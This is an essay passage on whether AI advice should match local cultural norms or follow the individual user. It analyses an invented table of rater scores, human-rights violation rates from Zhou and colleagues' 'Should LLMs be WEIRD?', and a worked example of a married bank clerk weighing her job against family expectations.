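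An assistant that gives advice has to suit its advice to each user, as well as reproduce a realistic spread of views. If 70% of users hold one view, the other 30% hold another, and the assistant picks between them at random in the same proportions, it will mismatch 42% of users on average (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Always assuming the majority view would mismatch 30%.

A better test is whether the advice still responds to what users say about themselves once they mention their country. A company can send the same request with different stated priorities, with and without the user's country, and have local raters score the advice. In these invented results, a higher score means stronger support for keeping the job.

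| Request | User puts career first | User puts family first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Country named | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Naming the country removed more than half of the effect of the user's own priorities. Someone who looked only at the average, which fell from 3.4 to 2.7, might mistake the change for successful adaptation.

### Whether advice should match local values

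Most of these tests rate an answer higher the closer it is to what people in a country think. Whether advice *should* match local opinion is a moral question. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, argue that matching has a drawback. They had five models answer the World Values Survey and three models judge whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. The first column of figures shows how strongly each model's answers leaned towards those of Western countries.

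| Model | Western leaning | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, Qwen and BLOOM, gave more culturally varied answers but were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to violate human rights. This gap appears only in comparison with GPT-4. Compared with GPT-3.5, the most Western-leaning model, the differences under the Universal Declaration were 0.1 and 1.7 points. Llama 3 leaned more Western than Qwen but had more violations under all four documents, and GPT-3.5 had the most under the Southeast Asian charter. The reported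 gap therefore reflects GPT-4's good performance and does not show that Western leanings protect rights.

The count of violations is also rough. The judges classified 91% of a sample of 150 answers correctly, so their error rate was larger than the gaps between models. They also marked it as a violation when GPT-4 answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running, although that answer describes an abuse without endorsing it.

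Regardless of these percentages, an assistant that always matched local opinion would sometimes have to endorse views such as "a man who cannot father children is not a real man". Llama 3 and BLOOM gave answers agreeing with that statement, and in the survey, people in some countries were much more likely to agree with it than people in others.

An assistant could match local norms. Advice has to work where the user lives, and a woman who defies her in-laws on an assistant's recommendation bears the consequences herself. The foreign company that built the assistant also has no mandate to reform her society. But people who ask for help with a conflict over local expectations are often those who fare worst under them, and siding with the majority would add to the pressure already on them.

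A second response is to adapt to local norms only where they respect a common set of minimum rights. These rights need not be purely Western, since Zhou and colleagues found that the regional charters share most of their core principles with the Universal Declaration. They suggest building the rights in through Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, though they expect this to resolve the conflict only partly. But people can agree on a principle and still disagree about what it requires. When two of the researchers classified the sample of answers, they disagreed on 12%, mainly about gender equality and discrimination. Whoever interprets the minimum rights could gradually expand them until they included all of one society's values.

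The third response is to follow the individual user, who knows her own life and has to live with the decision. However, what she says she wants may result from pressure. For example, a wife who has heard for months that good wives stay at home may tell the assistant that she wants to stop working.

A newly married bank clerk's husband and in-laws might expect her to leave her job, in a country where most people would agree with them.

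| What she tells the assistant | Match local norms | Apply only a floor of rights | Follow the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to keep working | Suggests giving way or compromising | Says the choice is hers but doesn't recommend either option | Helps her keep the job |
| She would rather stay at home | Supports leaving | Accepts leaving if she chooses freely | Helps her plan to leave |
| She doesn't know | Leans towards leaving | Doesn't recommend either option | Asks what matters to her |
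| Her husband has threatened her, and she asks how to placate him | May suggest patience | Says the threat is wrong and explains where to get help | Helps her placate him |

No column has a good answer in every row. The most defensible combination is to follow her wishes, apply the floor when someone threatens or forces her, and treat local norms as facts about her situation. The assistant can tell her how her in-laws are likely to react, which relative might mediate and what local employment law says, without assuming she shares the majority's view. If she says she would rather stay at home, the assistant can ask once whether she would still choose that if nobody objected to her working, and then accept her answer.

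Whether advice should match local norms or follow the user also affects how to read an audit. The widest gap in Jeripity Venkata's results was in a dilemma about a wife who did not want to give up her career. If advice should match local norms, the models made a cultural error by supporting her. If it should follow the user, they were right to support her, and the gap shows only that her wishes differed from the audit's estimate of local opinion.
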